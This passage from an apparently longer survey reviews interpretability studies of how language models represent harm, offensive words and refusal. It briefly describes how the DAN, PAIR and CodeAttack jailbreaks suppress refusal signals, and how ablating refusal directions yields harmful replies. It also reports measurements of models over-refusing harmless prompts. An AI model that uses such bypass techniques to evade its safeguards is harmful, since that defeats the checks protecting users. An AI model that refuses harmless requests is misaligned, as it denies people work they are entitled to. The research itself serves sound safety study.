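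Moving Latent Guard to the end of the prompt helped a lot, but its scores there mostly follow the model's decision to refuse. Part of the improvement also comes from the researchers' method of counting refusals by searching for set phrases. They audited 135 replies to harmful requests that this method had counted as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words.

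The two signals therefore seem to be real, but the one independent of refusal detects disguised harm poorly. It may be much simpler than a considered judgment about what a request would lead to.

### Recognising harm while writing

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, also looked for harm and refusal signals in the model's processing of its own reply, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of replies. The difference between the averages for harmful and harmless replies gave a harmfulness direction, and the difference between the averages for refusals and harmful replies gave a refusal direction. To get harmful replies, they ablated the model's original refusal direction.

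They then measured both signals in Llama for three jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training.

| Jailbreak | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN, which gives the model a persona | active | suppressed | strong |
| PAIR, which rewrites the request | suppressed | active | strong |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in code | suppressed | suppressed | moderate |

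With PAIR and CodeAttack, the model did not represent the prompt as harmful, but it did represent harm once it was writing the harmful reply. By then it usually kept answering. The same could happen with offensive text. A polite request for "a few honest lines about my brother-in-law" contains no insult, so any offensiveness signal might appear only when the model starts writing an insult.

The PAIR result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction before the reply begins. PAIR prompts activated that direction and the model still complied, so strong activation evidently doesn't guarantee a refusal.

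How far apart the two signals are also depends on the layer. In Llama, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12, where the directions from the prompt and the reply all lay close to a single axis. The harmfulness and refusal directions became nearly perpendicular only in late layers, so a researcher who looked only at layer 12 could reasonably conclude that they are the same signal.

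HARC is also the name of the researchers' training method, which ties the signals together. For a harmful prompt, it adds a penalty when either signal falls below a target *m*:

penalty = max(0, *m* − harm) + max(0, *m* − refusal)

If the target is 0.5 and a harmful prompt produces a harm reading of 0.6 and a refusal reading of 0.1, the penalty is 0.4, because the harm reading exceeds the target and the refusal reading falls 0.4 short. Training therefore strengthens the refusal signal until it accompanies the harm signal. For harmless prompts, any positive reading adds to the penalty. Similar penalties apply during the reply.

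Training that coupled the two signals cut the average success rate of jailbreaks by a factor of 4.67 in Llama and 4.75 in Qwen, and the models also refused fewer harmless requests. The training included written refusals as examples, so the coupling may not explain all of the improvement. If offensive wording raises the harm signal, coupling could make models more likely to refuse harmless requests that contain swearing. To prevent this, the harmless training prompts would probably have to include some swearing.

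### Harm or vocabulary?

Word counts did well in the Latent Guard comparison, so harmfulness probes may mainly detect words like "bomb". Bryan Maruyama and Daniele Pace tested this in an exploratory study of 39 training snapshots of Olmo 3 7B, from near its random starting state to the finished chat model. At each snapshot, they computed directions for seven kinds of harm, including hate speech and discrimination, by comparing harmful prompts with ordinary instructions.

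The AUROC was already about 0.9 or higher at the earliest snapshots, although the researchers had expected the directions to become better at detecting harm as the model learned. A model with random weights has learned nothing about harm, but it gives each word its own list of numbers, and a probe can use those numbers to recognise words from the probe's training examples.

The researchers then had a language model rewrite the test prompts in different words with the same meaning. The AUROC at early snapshots dropped to between 0.6 and 0.8. It rose unevenly during training and was high again in the finished model. Vocabulary therefore explains the early success, but the model seems to learn something more general later.

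Steering showed a similar progression. The researchers added directions from six snapshots to the finished model. The earliest directions either broke its output or failed to control refusal reliably. Directions from about 100,000 training steps onwards had modest but predictable effects, and those from after chat training had much larger effects. The model originally refused 32% of a mixture of harmful and harmless questions. Adding harmfulness could make it refuse almost all of them, while subtracting harmfulness lowered refusals only modestly. This fits the idea that harmfulness is one of several causes of refusal.

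In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell apart ten categories of harm in Qwen2.5-7B, using activations at the end of the prompt. They used only harmful prompts, so the probe had to identify the kind of harm rather than its presence. At the best layer, these were some of the results on 982 new prompts:

| Category | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Hate | 0.972 |
| Profanity | 0.938 |
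| Violence | 0.904 |
| Harassment | 0.889 |
| Average of all ten | 0.937 |

With shuffled labels, the average was 0.497, so the probe wasn't just memorising its training data. But with the real labels, the average was already 0.903 after the first of the model's 28 layers. Every prompt ends with the same template token, so any difference between prompts at that token must have come through the first layer's single round of attention. One round is enough to combine information about which words the prompt contains, but hardly enough to work out what the user is trying to do. The remaining layers reduced the probe's ranking errors by about a third, from 9.7% to 6.3%.

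Harassment had the lowest score of the ten categories, perhaps because it depends more on who is addressing whom than on particular words. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) found a similar contrast in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, where the signal for hate speech began around layer 11 on average and the signal for social stereotypes around layer 19. A stereotype often contains no offensive word, so a model would need more processing to recognise it.

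Vocabulary could also explain why probes still detect harmful prompts after researchers remove a model's refusals. Llorente-Saguer found that probes detected these prompts about equally well in ordinary chat models and in versions without the refusal direction. But removing refusal leaves the words of the prompt unchanged, so a probe that detected only words would also work equally well in both. The result therefore doesn't show that the altered models still represent the requests as harmful. A probe can even rely on punctuation. The harmful prompts in one popular collection all end with a full stop, while the usual harmless ones mostly don't, and Llorente-Saguer had to strip the punctuation to prevent a probe from using this difference.

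But the activations contain more than information about vocabulary. When Mishra and colleagues trained linear probes on 2,000 examples per class, the probes ranked persuasively worded requests better than a sentence-embedding classifier did in all 15 models.

A probe for offensiveness should respond to vocabulary when it predicts how offensive people find individual words. An untrained copy of the model would be a useful control, because its activations for "bastard" are unrelated to those for "wanker". If a probe could predict the ratings of new words from the trained model's activations but not from the untrained copy's, the model must have learned what offensive words have in common.

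### Hate as an input to the harm judgment

Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. A model might therefore represent the harmfulness of hate speech and fraud in partly different ways but refuse both in much the same way.

In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) investigated what the category-specific part does. In three models, they computed a harmfulness direction for each of 11 categories from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar topics and sentence forms. They also computed a general direction from pairs covering all the categories. They then removed the component along the general direction from each category's direction, leaving a residual. For example, if the general direction is (1, 0) and the direction for hate is (4, 3), the residual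 is (0, 3), which contains whatever distinguishes hate from harm in general.

The researchers added each residual to harmless requests and repeated the reply inversion test. The residuals for hate, harassment and violence (a single category) and for adult content increased "Certainly" answers the most in all three models. These are also the categories closest to slurs and sexual words, which people in most countries rate as the most taboo. The rankings of the 11 categories were very similar across models (correlations of 0.89 to 0.97), but they agreed less when the researchers measured refusals instead (0.59 to 0.80).

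In Qwen2.5-7B, the two effects came apart:

| Residual added | Increase in "Certainly" answers | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 60.6 points | 1.0% |
| Illegal activity | 5.1 points | 7.1% |

Something specific to hate, harassment and violence made Qwen judge harmless requests harmful but almost never made it refuse them. Within each model, categories that raised harm judgments more also tended to raise refusals more. The Qwen result is an exception, and it shows that a strong effect on the harm judgment need not lead to refusal.

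The residual measures more than offensiveness, because the category includes terrorism along with racial hatred and cyberbullying. One of the category's pairs contrasts a post mocking an ethnic group as subhuman with a post celebrating the group's contributions, so the residual may also contain the difference between hostility and praise. The paper describes random-direction controls only for a separate experiment, so some of the "Certainly" answers could be a side effect of strong steering.

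That separate experiment suggests how offensiveness could contribute to a judgment of harm. The researchers added each residual at one layer, where it was perpendicular to general harm, and measured the activations in later layers. Most residuals made those activations more similar to general harm, and had a larger effect than random perpendicular directions. The later layers evidently converted part of the category-specific signal into a general one.

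A representation of offensiveness might also be one of several inputs to the harm judgment. If so, removing it should make the model judge a request full of slurs as less harmful, but have little effect on its judgment of a polite request for help taking out a loan in a neighbour's name.

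## From features for hate and harm to refusal

If offensiveness is one input to a model's judgment of harm, researchers should be able to trace a path from a feature for insults or slurs to the features that produce a refusal. They can use sparse autoencoder features for this because these can be changed one at a time.

### Hatred and slurs in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. The largest had about 34 million features, including separate ones for profanity, for insulting language (especially about minorities and religions), for racist slurs, and for slurs about sexual orientation and gender identity. Claude 3 Sonnet therefore seems to have distinguished kinds of offensive language that a toxicity classifier groups together. The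 researchers didn't check whether any of these features is more active for words that people rate as more offensive.

To test whether such features affect the output, they held one related to hatred and slurs at 20 times the highest value it had reached in sample text. Claude then alternated between racist tirades and attacks on itself for writing them. It called the text hate speech from "a deplorable bot" that should be eliminated from the internet. The researchers found this unnerving and thought it suggested an internal conflict. They stressed that Claude would not necessarily write such things in normal use.

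The self-criticism may have a less dramatic explanation. The feature may only push Claude towards hateful text, and other parts of the model might then condemn that text as they would condemn anyone else's hate speech. Alternatively, the feature may represent hate speech as a topic, including people's objections to it. The self-criticism may also just be more abuse, because calling someone deplorable and wanting them eliminated is itself abusive. An experimenter could test the first explanation by strengthening the feature while Claude continues a fixed, polite reply. If Claude still started condemning itself, it could not be reacting to hateful text it had just written.

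The researchers also set the feature to 20 times its maximum value, although they typically used values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times, the output usually became nonsense. The result at 20 times is weak evidence about the effect of one slur in an ordinary prompt.

Claude did not refuse anything in this experiment, but another result in the same paper is closer to the question. The researchers gave Claude a request for instructions to make an illegal drug, followed by a reply that began with "I", and looked for the features that most raised the score of "cannot" as the next word. They used attribution, an estimate of how much a word's score would change if a feature were switched off. For example, if a feature has an activation of 4 and each unit raises the score by 0.5, its attribution is 2. Attribution is an approximation, but in two other prompts it had a correlation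 of about 0.8 with the effect of removing features.

The feature with the highest attribution was a general one for harm, active on texts about drugs, credit-card theft, slurs, violence and abuse. A feature that responds to slurs therefore appears to have supported a refusal. But the request was about drugs and contained no slurs, so we don't know whether a slur in a prompt would activate this feature strongly enough to make Claude refuse.

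### Particular harms and harmful requests in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced refusals in more detail in a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced some of the model's components with more interpretable features and drew an attribution graph for each prompt. Each graph shows which features raise or lower the activation of others, and it ends at one chosen word of the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually began its refusals with "I", so the researchers worked backwards from that word.

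When a model was asked how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activated features for bombs and other weapons. Together with the word "make", these activated features for making a bomb, which activated features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those request features, combined with features for the user-assistant conversation format, activated general features for harmful requests and refusals, which made the model more likely to output "I".

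A model can also refuse a request that contains only harmless words. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because mixing them produces a toxic gas, but it would write one for either chemical alone.

The researchers then looked at how features are connected in general, rather than for a single prompt. The features that feed into a general harmful-request feature often represent particular kinds of harm, and they respond to ordinary text as well as to conversations. The harmful-request feature in turn feeds into other features, including some for refusal. Across 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features consistently influenced refusals, and they fell into loose groups by meaning.

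This led the researchers to suggest that a model learns about many kinds of harm from ordinary text, and that fine-tuning then connects these to a general category of harmful requests. As evidence, they found very few refusal features when they looked for features using only the kind of text models learn from before fine-tuning. If they are right, a slur in a novel could activate a feature for slurs without making refusal more likely. Whether the same slur in a user's message makes the model refuse would depend on which connections fine-tuning had strengthened. Profanity might be only weakly connected to refusal, since plenty of people swear in harmless requests.

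The November edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) presents preliminary results showing that harm and refusal features can also work together less directly. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a statement that the user intended to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give.

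Claude still represented which option was correct, since a feature for correct answers was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases. But the attention heads that normally pick out the correct option no longer did so reliably. Features that detect harm interacted with a feature for refusing and offering an alternative, which reduced the heads' attention to the correct option. Before fine-tuning, the model answered every question correctly even with the harmful statement added, which fits the idea that fine-tuning connects harm to refusal.

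Intervening on the one refusal feature restored most of the lost accuracy, but intervening on a harm-detection feature at the correct option didn't do so consistently. Anthropic suggests that the model may detect harm with many features spread over many layers. The same could be true of offensiveness, so even if changing one feature for insults didn't affect refusal, changing others might.

### Harm features and refusal features in Gemma and Llama

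Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this connection in two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used seven categories of harmful request that the models usually refused. One category combined hate, violence and other harm, and the others included adult content, fraud and illegal activity.

For each category, the researchers took the ten features at each layer that were most similar to the model's refusal direction. They then used attribution to estimate how strongly each of these favoured "I" as the first word of the reply, and kept the top 20. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama were on the list for every category. The researchers called these refusal features, and called the remaining features on each list harm features.

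The researchers changed either the harm features or the refusal features while holding the other group at its original values. In every category, the refusal features had a larger effect on whether the model refused, even when the harm features were chosen for that category. In Llama, the harm features had little effect on their own. Changing both groups together had the least effect for adult content and child abuse, perhaps because these requests were so extreme.

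They then turned down the harm features without holding the refusal features fixed, and measured the refusal features at the template markers at the end of the prompt. The suppression rate is the share of the refusal features' activation that disappears:

suppression = (activation before − activation after) / activation before

If the refusal features had a total activation of 10 before and 5.2 after, the suppression rate would be 0.48. These are the averages over all seven categories:

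| Model | Features turned down | Suppression of refusal features | Drop in probability of "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | harm | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | random | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | harm | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | random | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Turning down the harm features roughly halved the activation of the refusal features in both models. The two experiments are good evidence of mediation in Llama. Its harm features seem to work mainly through the refusal features, since they had a substantial effect only when the refusal features could change. The comparison isn't exact, because one experiment counted harmful replies and the other measured the probability of a single word. In Gemma, the harm features had more effect on their own, and Yeo and colleagues suggest that they may also influence refusal directly.

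It's less clear that the harm features represent harm. The researchers selected them for being similar to the refusal direction and for raising the probability of "I", so reducing their activation was likely to make "I" less probable whatever they represent. Their average cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.19, not much lower than 0.23 for the refusal features. Some appeared in several categories and seemed to concern legal terms or consequences, so they could represent later steps between recognising harm and refusing.

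The selection also limits what we can learn about offensiveness from the study. If a feature for insults pointed in a very different direction from refusal, it would not have been on the first list, even if it activated refusal features a few layers later. Because the figures are averages, they don't show how much of the effect is due to hate, let alone to offensive words.

The random control is also weaker than it looks. The researchers used 100 times as many random features as harm features, but the intervention rescales a feature's activation, which has no effect if the feature is inactive, and most random features are presumably inactive on any given prompt.

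Another of their experiments shows that harm features can stay active without causing a refusal. They compared harmful requests worded to look innocent with plainly worded versions that the models refused.

| Disguised requests | Drop in refusal features: Gemma | Drop in refusal features: Llama | Drop in harm features: Gemma | Drop in harm features: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 73% | 40% | 49% | 10% |
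| Still refused | 18% | 10% | 30% | 5% |

When Llama answered a disguised request, its harm features were almost as active as for the plain version, while its refusal features were much less active. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' evidence that harm and refusal are separate signals. The harm features dropped much more in Gemma than in Llama. Yeo and colleagues think this may be because features often respond to specific words, which rewording removes.

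The refusal features also seem to follow the model's decision rather than the harm in the request. The researchers trained probes on plainly worded requests and tested them on disguised harmful ones that the models had answered. In Llama, a probe that used only refusal features classified 66% of these requests as harmless, which the paper counts as correct because the model had treated them as harmless. A probe that used the whole activation classified 97% of them as harmful, which the paper counts as a failure. "Harmful" would be the right label if the goal were to detect harm, but the 97% is little evidence that the probe can do so, because all the test requests were harmful and even the random baseline classified 99% of the disguised ones as harmful.

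### How training could connect insults to refusal

If fine-tuning connects offensive content to refusal, reward models are one way it could happen. A reward model is a separate network that scores replies, and developers train the chat model to write replies that score well. In *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained two small reward models on about 102,000 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair marked as preferred. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find features that differ between preferred and rejected replies. For each feature, they calculated this score:

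*s* = (*h*₊ − *h*₋) / (*h*₊ + *h*₋ + *C*)

Here *h*₊ is the feature's total activation for the preferred replies, *h*₋ is its total for the rejected ones, and *C* is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme scores. For example, if *h*₊ is 200, *h*₋ is 800, and *C* is 1,000, the feature's score is −600 / 2,000 = −0.3.

One of the features with a negative score responds to insulting and derogatory language. The researchers combined it with 31 other safety-related features into a safety score for each pair of replies. They added the activations of features with positive scores, subtracted those of features with negative scores, adjusted for length, and compared the two replies. In one pair, a user asks the model to curse out a friend. The preferred reply declines, while the rejected one swears and calls the friend names. The pair's safety score is high, at 8.09, which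 matches the human preference.

In another pair, a user asks for rude things to say. The preferred reply lists fairly mild phrases and the rejected one swears at the user, yet the safety score is −7.26. The insult feature should have pushed the score the other way. The score depends on 32 features, so others may have outweighed it, but the example suggests the score is unreliable for single pairs.

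The safety score is also the researchers' own measure, not the reward model's output. They didn't test whether changing the insult feature changes the reward. They did strengthen a different feature, which responds to refusals of harmful requests and to text that discourages hate speech. This raised the reward for preferred replies by an average of 1.04 in 20 safety-related pairs and 0.02 in 20 ordinary ones. This is decent preliminary evidence that one safety feature affects the reward, though they didn't compare it with a random feature.

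The safety scores helped clean the training data. When Shi and colleagues removed the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores and retrained the smaller reward model, its result on a safety benchmark rose from 92.3 to 94.2, compared with 93.0 when they removed random pairs. The larger model's result rose from 94.9 to 96.5, but fell to 94.3 when they removed random pairs.

If a reward model penalises insults, a chat model asked for an insult can get a higher reward by declining than by complying. Over many examples, it could learn to refuse such requests. But it could also learn to give a milder answer, like the list of rude phrases. GPT-2 similarly learned to write less toxic text without refusing.

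This sort of training gives a model much less reason to refuse a user who merely swears. Both replies in a pair answer the same message, so a swear word in that message can't explain why people preferred one reply. People could still teach the model to refuse by preferring refusals whenever a user swears. That preference would be about the reply, but an insult feature that responds to the reply's wording would not capture it.

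### How far to trust the features

Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most, often with a language model's help. The name may describe the topic correctly but not the text's stance on it. In *SAFER*, the top-ranked feature has a score of 0.59, which means it is more active for preferred replies, yet GPT-4o described it as capturing text that engages in or promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. The paper also lists as unsafe a feature whose description is about avoiding violence and showing respect. Both features probably respond to harmful topics whether the reply promotes the harm or objects to it. The hatred feature in Claude 3 Sonnet could be similar, which would help explain the mixture of hate speech and self-criticism.

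A feature's name can also be too specific. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for April 2025 re-examined a feature that seemed to represent making bombs, based on its strongest examples in a public dataset. When tested on more varied prompts, the feature reached 89% of its highest activation in those examples for "How to make a bomb", 114% for a question about what "bomb" means in slang, and 115% for a username containing the letters "bomb". A feature named after hateful uses of a slur might be just as active when a linguist asks where the word comes from.

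The examples that activate a feature most strongly are especially uninformative about whether it is graded. Templeton and colleagues found that features become less specific as their activation weakens. They suggest that a weak activation might reflect the model's uncertainty about whether the concept is present, or that the text is about something related. If a feature for insults is half as active for "silly" as for "moron", the model could be representing "silly" as a milder insult or as less likely to be an insult at all. Comparing the activations with human ratings wouldn't settle this, because people may also disagree most about whether mild words are insults.

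Features also leave part of the computation unexplained. In Claude 3 Sonnet, they left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unaccounted for. Attribution graphs put whatever the features miss into error nodes, which researchers can't interpret. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a harmless question about how to detect a bomb when the letters of "bomb" had spaces between them. When Anthropic's researchers traced a closely related refusal back from the harmful-request features, they found mostly error nodes and could only guess at the cause.

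The choice of training text affects which features a sparse autoencoder can find. The one for Claude 3 Sonnet was trained on text without conversations between users and assistants, so it may have missed features that matter mainly for refusal. Yeo and colleagues used autoencoders trained on models that had not yet learned to chat. These reconstructed Gemma's refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86, and further training on conversations raised this to 0.98. The autoencoders therefore captured most of the refusal direction before the further training, but a feature specific to how a chat model treats insults could be harder to recover.

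Most of these studies also explain only the first word or two of a refusal. A first word such as "I" can also begin a helpful answer, and the model normally states its reason for refusing later. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) examines replies to messages about suicidal thoughts. It builds graphs for several words of the model's own reply, then ranks features by their average importance across those words. This method could show whether a feature for insults affects the decision to refuse or only the explanation that follows. But the graphs leave out less influential features, so they could miss an effect spread thinly over many features for offensive language.

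## Single words that make a model refuse

Researchers can also measure a word's effect on refusal without tracing features, by changing one word in a prompt and counting refusals. *Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) does this for eight open chat models with up to 27 billion parameters, then examines what the words change inside the models. The paper uses "fear" to mean how much a word raises the refusal rate, not an emotion.

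### Adding one unrelated word

The researchers used harmful requests that the models often answered, so that refusals could increase. They added one unrelated word, such as "bomb", to each request, using a list of 99 words about harmful things. They sampled ten replies to each prompt, and another model checked whether each reply contained a refusal, even in one sentence. When the word came at the end of the prompt, refusals rose in all eight models, by 10 percentage points in the smallest and 49 in the largest.

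Qwen3.5-4B, the model on which the researchers developed their methods, could usually tell which word didn't belong when asked in a separate chat. Even on prompts where it reliably identified the word, adding that word to the end of the prompt raised refusals by 33 points.

This experiment compared each prompt only with its original version, so part of the increase could come from adding any stray word to the end of a prompt. The next experiment matched each harmful word with a neutral one for comparison.

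### What the harmful words have in common

The researchers crossed 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden" or "illegal" and "compass". For each of the 2,304 combinations, they added one word or the other to the end of the prompt and recorded the activation *x* at the last two tokens before the reply. Zhao and colleagues had found that activations at the end of the prompt mostly follow the decision to refuse. The researchers then subtracted one version from the other:

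*D* = *x*(harmful word) − *x*(neutral word)

This removes whatever the two versions share, including the prompt itself and the effect of adding any word at all. The difference can still vary with the prompt and with the pair of words, so they split it into four parts:

*D* = shared shift + prompt effect + word effect + interaction

A toy example with two prompts, two pairs and a single number for each difference shows how this works:

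| | bomb − garden | illegal − compass | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The shared shift is the overall average, 3. Prompt 1 is 1 above it and prompt 2 is 1 below, so the prompt effects cancel out. The word effects do too. We can separate these effects because every pair appears with every prompt. If "bomb" had appeared only with prompt 1 and "illegal" only with prompt 2, we couldn't tell whether the difference between 5 and 1 came from the words or the prompts. Real differences contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same for each.

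In Qwen3.5-4B, the shared shift accounted for 30% of the squared length of the differences at one of the two tokens, the word effects for 15%, the prompts for 32%, and interactions for 23%. For 21 of the 24 words, the average difference had a cosine similarity of 0.82 to 0.96 with the shared shift. The three exceptions, "rifle", "bomb" and "grenade", also had the weakest effects on refusal.

The shift also generalised to prompts and words that the researchers had left out when computing it. In 95% of these cases, the harmful word had a higher reading than its neutral partner. Larger differences in the reading went with larger increases in refusal.

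What the shift represents is less certain. It could partly be unpleasantness or arousal, because the neutral words match the harmful ones in length but not in emotional tone. For example, "garden" is both more pleasant and calmer than "bomb". It would have been useful to also pair the harmful words with sad but harmless ones, such as "funeral".

### Adding and subtracting the shift

To test whether the shift causes refusals, the researchers computed it separately for each of the eight models. They then changed the activations at only the two tokens before the reply, subtracting 1.5 times the shift for prompts that ended in an added harmful word and adding the same amount for the original prompts.

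As controls, the researchers tried random directions of the same length as the real shift, which changed refusals by at most 2 percentage points. They also strengthened one random direction until it altered the model's predictions on harmless prompts as much as the real shift did, which took 1.7 to 4.7 times the original strength. The table gives the effects in percentage points. The middle column is calculated from the paper's rounded figures, and a negative number there means refusals rose.

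| Model | Refusals removed by subtracting the shift | Removed by the strengthened random direction | Refusals created by adding the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 10 | 4 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 28 | −2 | 39 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 | 0 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 22 | 11 | 25 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25 | 14 | 28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 11 | 3 | 9 |
| Phi-4-mini | 9 | 2 | 10 |

The shift clearly influences refusal in every model. But in the two largest Qwen models, the strengthened random direction removed about half as many refusals as the real shift did, so some of the shift's effect there may come from disturbing the model in general. With only one such random direction per model, it is hard to know how much.

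Subtracting the shift undid between 41% (in Llama) and 92% (in Phi and the smallest Qwen) of the increase in refusals that the added word had caused. This comes close to a proper test of mediation, but the researchers didn't subtract the shift from the original prompts, where it might also have lowered refusals. However, the models refused only 3 to 22% of the originals in an overlapping set of prompts, so a general drop in refusals could explain little of the result.

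The shift explains much less of the over-refusal that models show on ordinary prompts. Qwen3.5-4B refused 89% of the prompts in OR-Bench Hard-1K, a collection of harmless requests that sound unsafe. Subtracting three times the shift lowered this rate by only 21.5 percentage points. The model followed instructions as well as before and did about equally well on school mathematics problems, so subtracting more might have prevented more refusals. But most of these refusals remained even when twice the amount used in the table was subtracted.

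### A ranking of 71,583 words

The researchers next measured how far each of 71,583 English words moved the activation along the shift when added to the end of 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse. The word rankings from two halves of the prompts had a correlation of 0.95, so the measurement was very stable.

Sexual terms, words for sexual crimes, and slurs are at the top. Words about weapons and hacking are also high, but below them. The difference grew when the researchers repeated the scan with 40 harmless prompts that contained nothing alarming and that the model almost never refused. This table gives some words' percentiles, where 99 means that a word ranks above 99% of the others:

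| Word | Prompts the model over-refuses | Clean prompts |
|---|---|---|
| hack | 99 | 49 |
| gun | 98 | 65 |
| meth | 98 | 42 |
| bomb | 97 | 70 |
| shoot | 91 | 25 |

The ten words that ranked highest in the clean scan were mostly sexual terms and slurs, and all ten were also in the top 0.2% of the other scan. When the researchers added each one to 20 new clean prompts, the model refused 26 to 58% of the time, depending on the word. Neutral words led to refusals at most 2% of the time, except for one word at 9%.

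The contrast probably arises because the model treats the added word as part of the request, as it did in 98.6% of the refusals in this experiment. "Pornographic" at the end of a request for a story changes what kind of story the user seems to want, whereas "bomb" at the end of a question about gardening changes very little. In a prompt that already sounds dangerous, "bomb" could easily cause a refusal. The lowest-ranked words, which name playful or literary styles, also fit this explanation. When the researchers added them to harmless prompts that the model over-refused, it refused less and answered in the style that the word named.

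If this is right, the added word has its effect partly by changing what the request appears to mean. The two scans also differ in prompt length as well as in how alarming the prompts are. The clean prompts were 90 to 170 words long, while the others averaged 19, so one extra word may have mattered less in the clean prompts.

The top words in the ranking seem to name things that chat models often refuse to write about, or to appear in text about those things. The ranking doesn't look like a scale of offensiveness, because the top words include some slurs but also "erotic", "infanticide" and "antisemitic", which aren't insults in themselves. Tabooness might fit better, since people avoid many sexual words without finding them insulting, but it wouldn't explain "antisemitic".

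### Does the ranking predict refusals?

To check the ranking, the researchers chose 40 words from across its range and added them to new prompts that each model refused about half the time. Half of these prompts were harmless. In Qwen3.5-4B, words from the bottom 1% of the ranking lowered refusals by 16.5 points, and words from the top 1% raised them by 36.7. Across the 40 words, the correlation between the ranking and the change in refusals was 0.92. In the other seven models, each with its own ranking, it ranged from 0.54 in Llama to 0.96 in the smallest Qwen.

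The clean scan predicted refusals less well, with a correlation of 0.55 in Qwen3.5-4B. It ranked "proteins" and "phytoplankton" high, though neither word affected refusals. Its middle percentiles, including the 70th for "bomb", are therefore less reliable than its placement of sexual terms and slurs at the top.

The words that most strongly cause refusal are only partly the same across models. The other seven models' word rankings correlated with Qwen3.5-4B's at 0.36 to 0.76, and the closest matches were within the Qwen family. Still, 60 words were in the top 1% (about 700 words) for all eight models. The true similarity may be somewhat higher, because the researchers used only eight prompts to rank the words for the other seven models, which makes those rankings noisier.

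### A list of bad words is not a set of ratings

The paper doesn't compare the ranking with people's ratings of offensiveness. The closest it comes is a plot of the ranking that highlights 561 words from a list of "bad words" by Luis von Ahn of Carnegie Mellon University, but it gives no figures for how high those words rank. It gives detailed figures for the 99 harmful words from the first experiment, all of which are above the 84th percentile, with 52 in the top 1%. These high ranks are largely expected, because 24 of the 99 words had helped to define the shift.

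Even exact figures for the 561 words would reveal little about degrees of offensiveness, because the list doesn't distinguish a vicious slur from a mild vulgarity. It also contains words that hardly anyone would call offensive. *'Beach' to 'Bitch'* (2022), a study of inappropriate words in automatic transcripts of children's videos, reports that, according to the list's curators, many people may not find some of its more than 1,300 words offensive. The list includes "killer", which can also refer to a killer whale. *HaT5* (2022) used the list to detect hate speech, but first removed 160 words, including "canadian", "european" and "angry".

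If the listed words ranked high on average, that would show only that a model separates two rough groups. A much better test would use the English ratings from the 17-country study to check whether, among equally taboo words, the ones people find more offensive rank higher. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita have released their full rankings, so this test wouldn't require running a model.

### From the word to the end of the prompt

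When the researchers gave Qwen3.5-4B single words without a prompt, the words' readings along the shift had correlations between −0.35 and 0.04 with their positions in the clean ranking. At least in this model, that rules out the obvious explanation for the ranking, that a word like "pornographic" gets a high reading as soon as the model processes it and the reading carries over to the end of the prompt.

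The words' activations did contain the necessary information in other directions. A ridge regression on a word's activation predicted its position with a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.46 for a regression on only the word's length, frequency and number of tokens. The model must therefore convert this information into the shared shift later.

To find where the conversion happens, the researchers added up what each component writes along the shift at the end of the prompt. The MLPs wrote 73% of the shift, Gated DeltaNet mixers 24%, and ordinary attention 3%. Nearly all of the shift came from layer 18 of 32 onwards. Gated DeltaNet mixers pass along a running summary of earlier tokens and replace ordinary attention in most of this model's layers. Attention from the end of the prompt was also no higher to a harmful word than to its neutral partner.

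An MLP processes each token separately, so other components must carry the information about the harmful word to the end of the prompt, in a form that has little effect on the reading, before the MLPs turn it into the shift. Suppose the shift points along (1, 0) and the activation at a slur is (0, 3), so its reading is 0. Another component copies (0, 3) to the last token, where the reading is still 0. An MLP neuron there has the key (0, 1) and the value (0.5, 0). The dot product of the activation with the key is 3, so the neuron adds about 3 × (0.5, 0) = (1.5, 0), which raises the reading to about 1.5.

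An offensiveness direction at the word could cause the shift in the same way. One could test this by finding a direction at the word that predicts human ratings of offensiveness, ablating it there, and measuring whether the shift at the end of the prompt shrinks. The tracing covers only one model, and models with ordinary attention in every layer may divide the computation differently.

### Replacing one word

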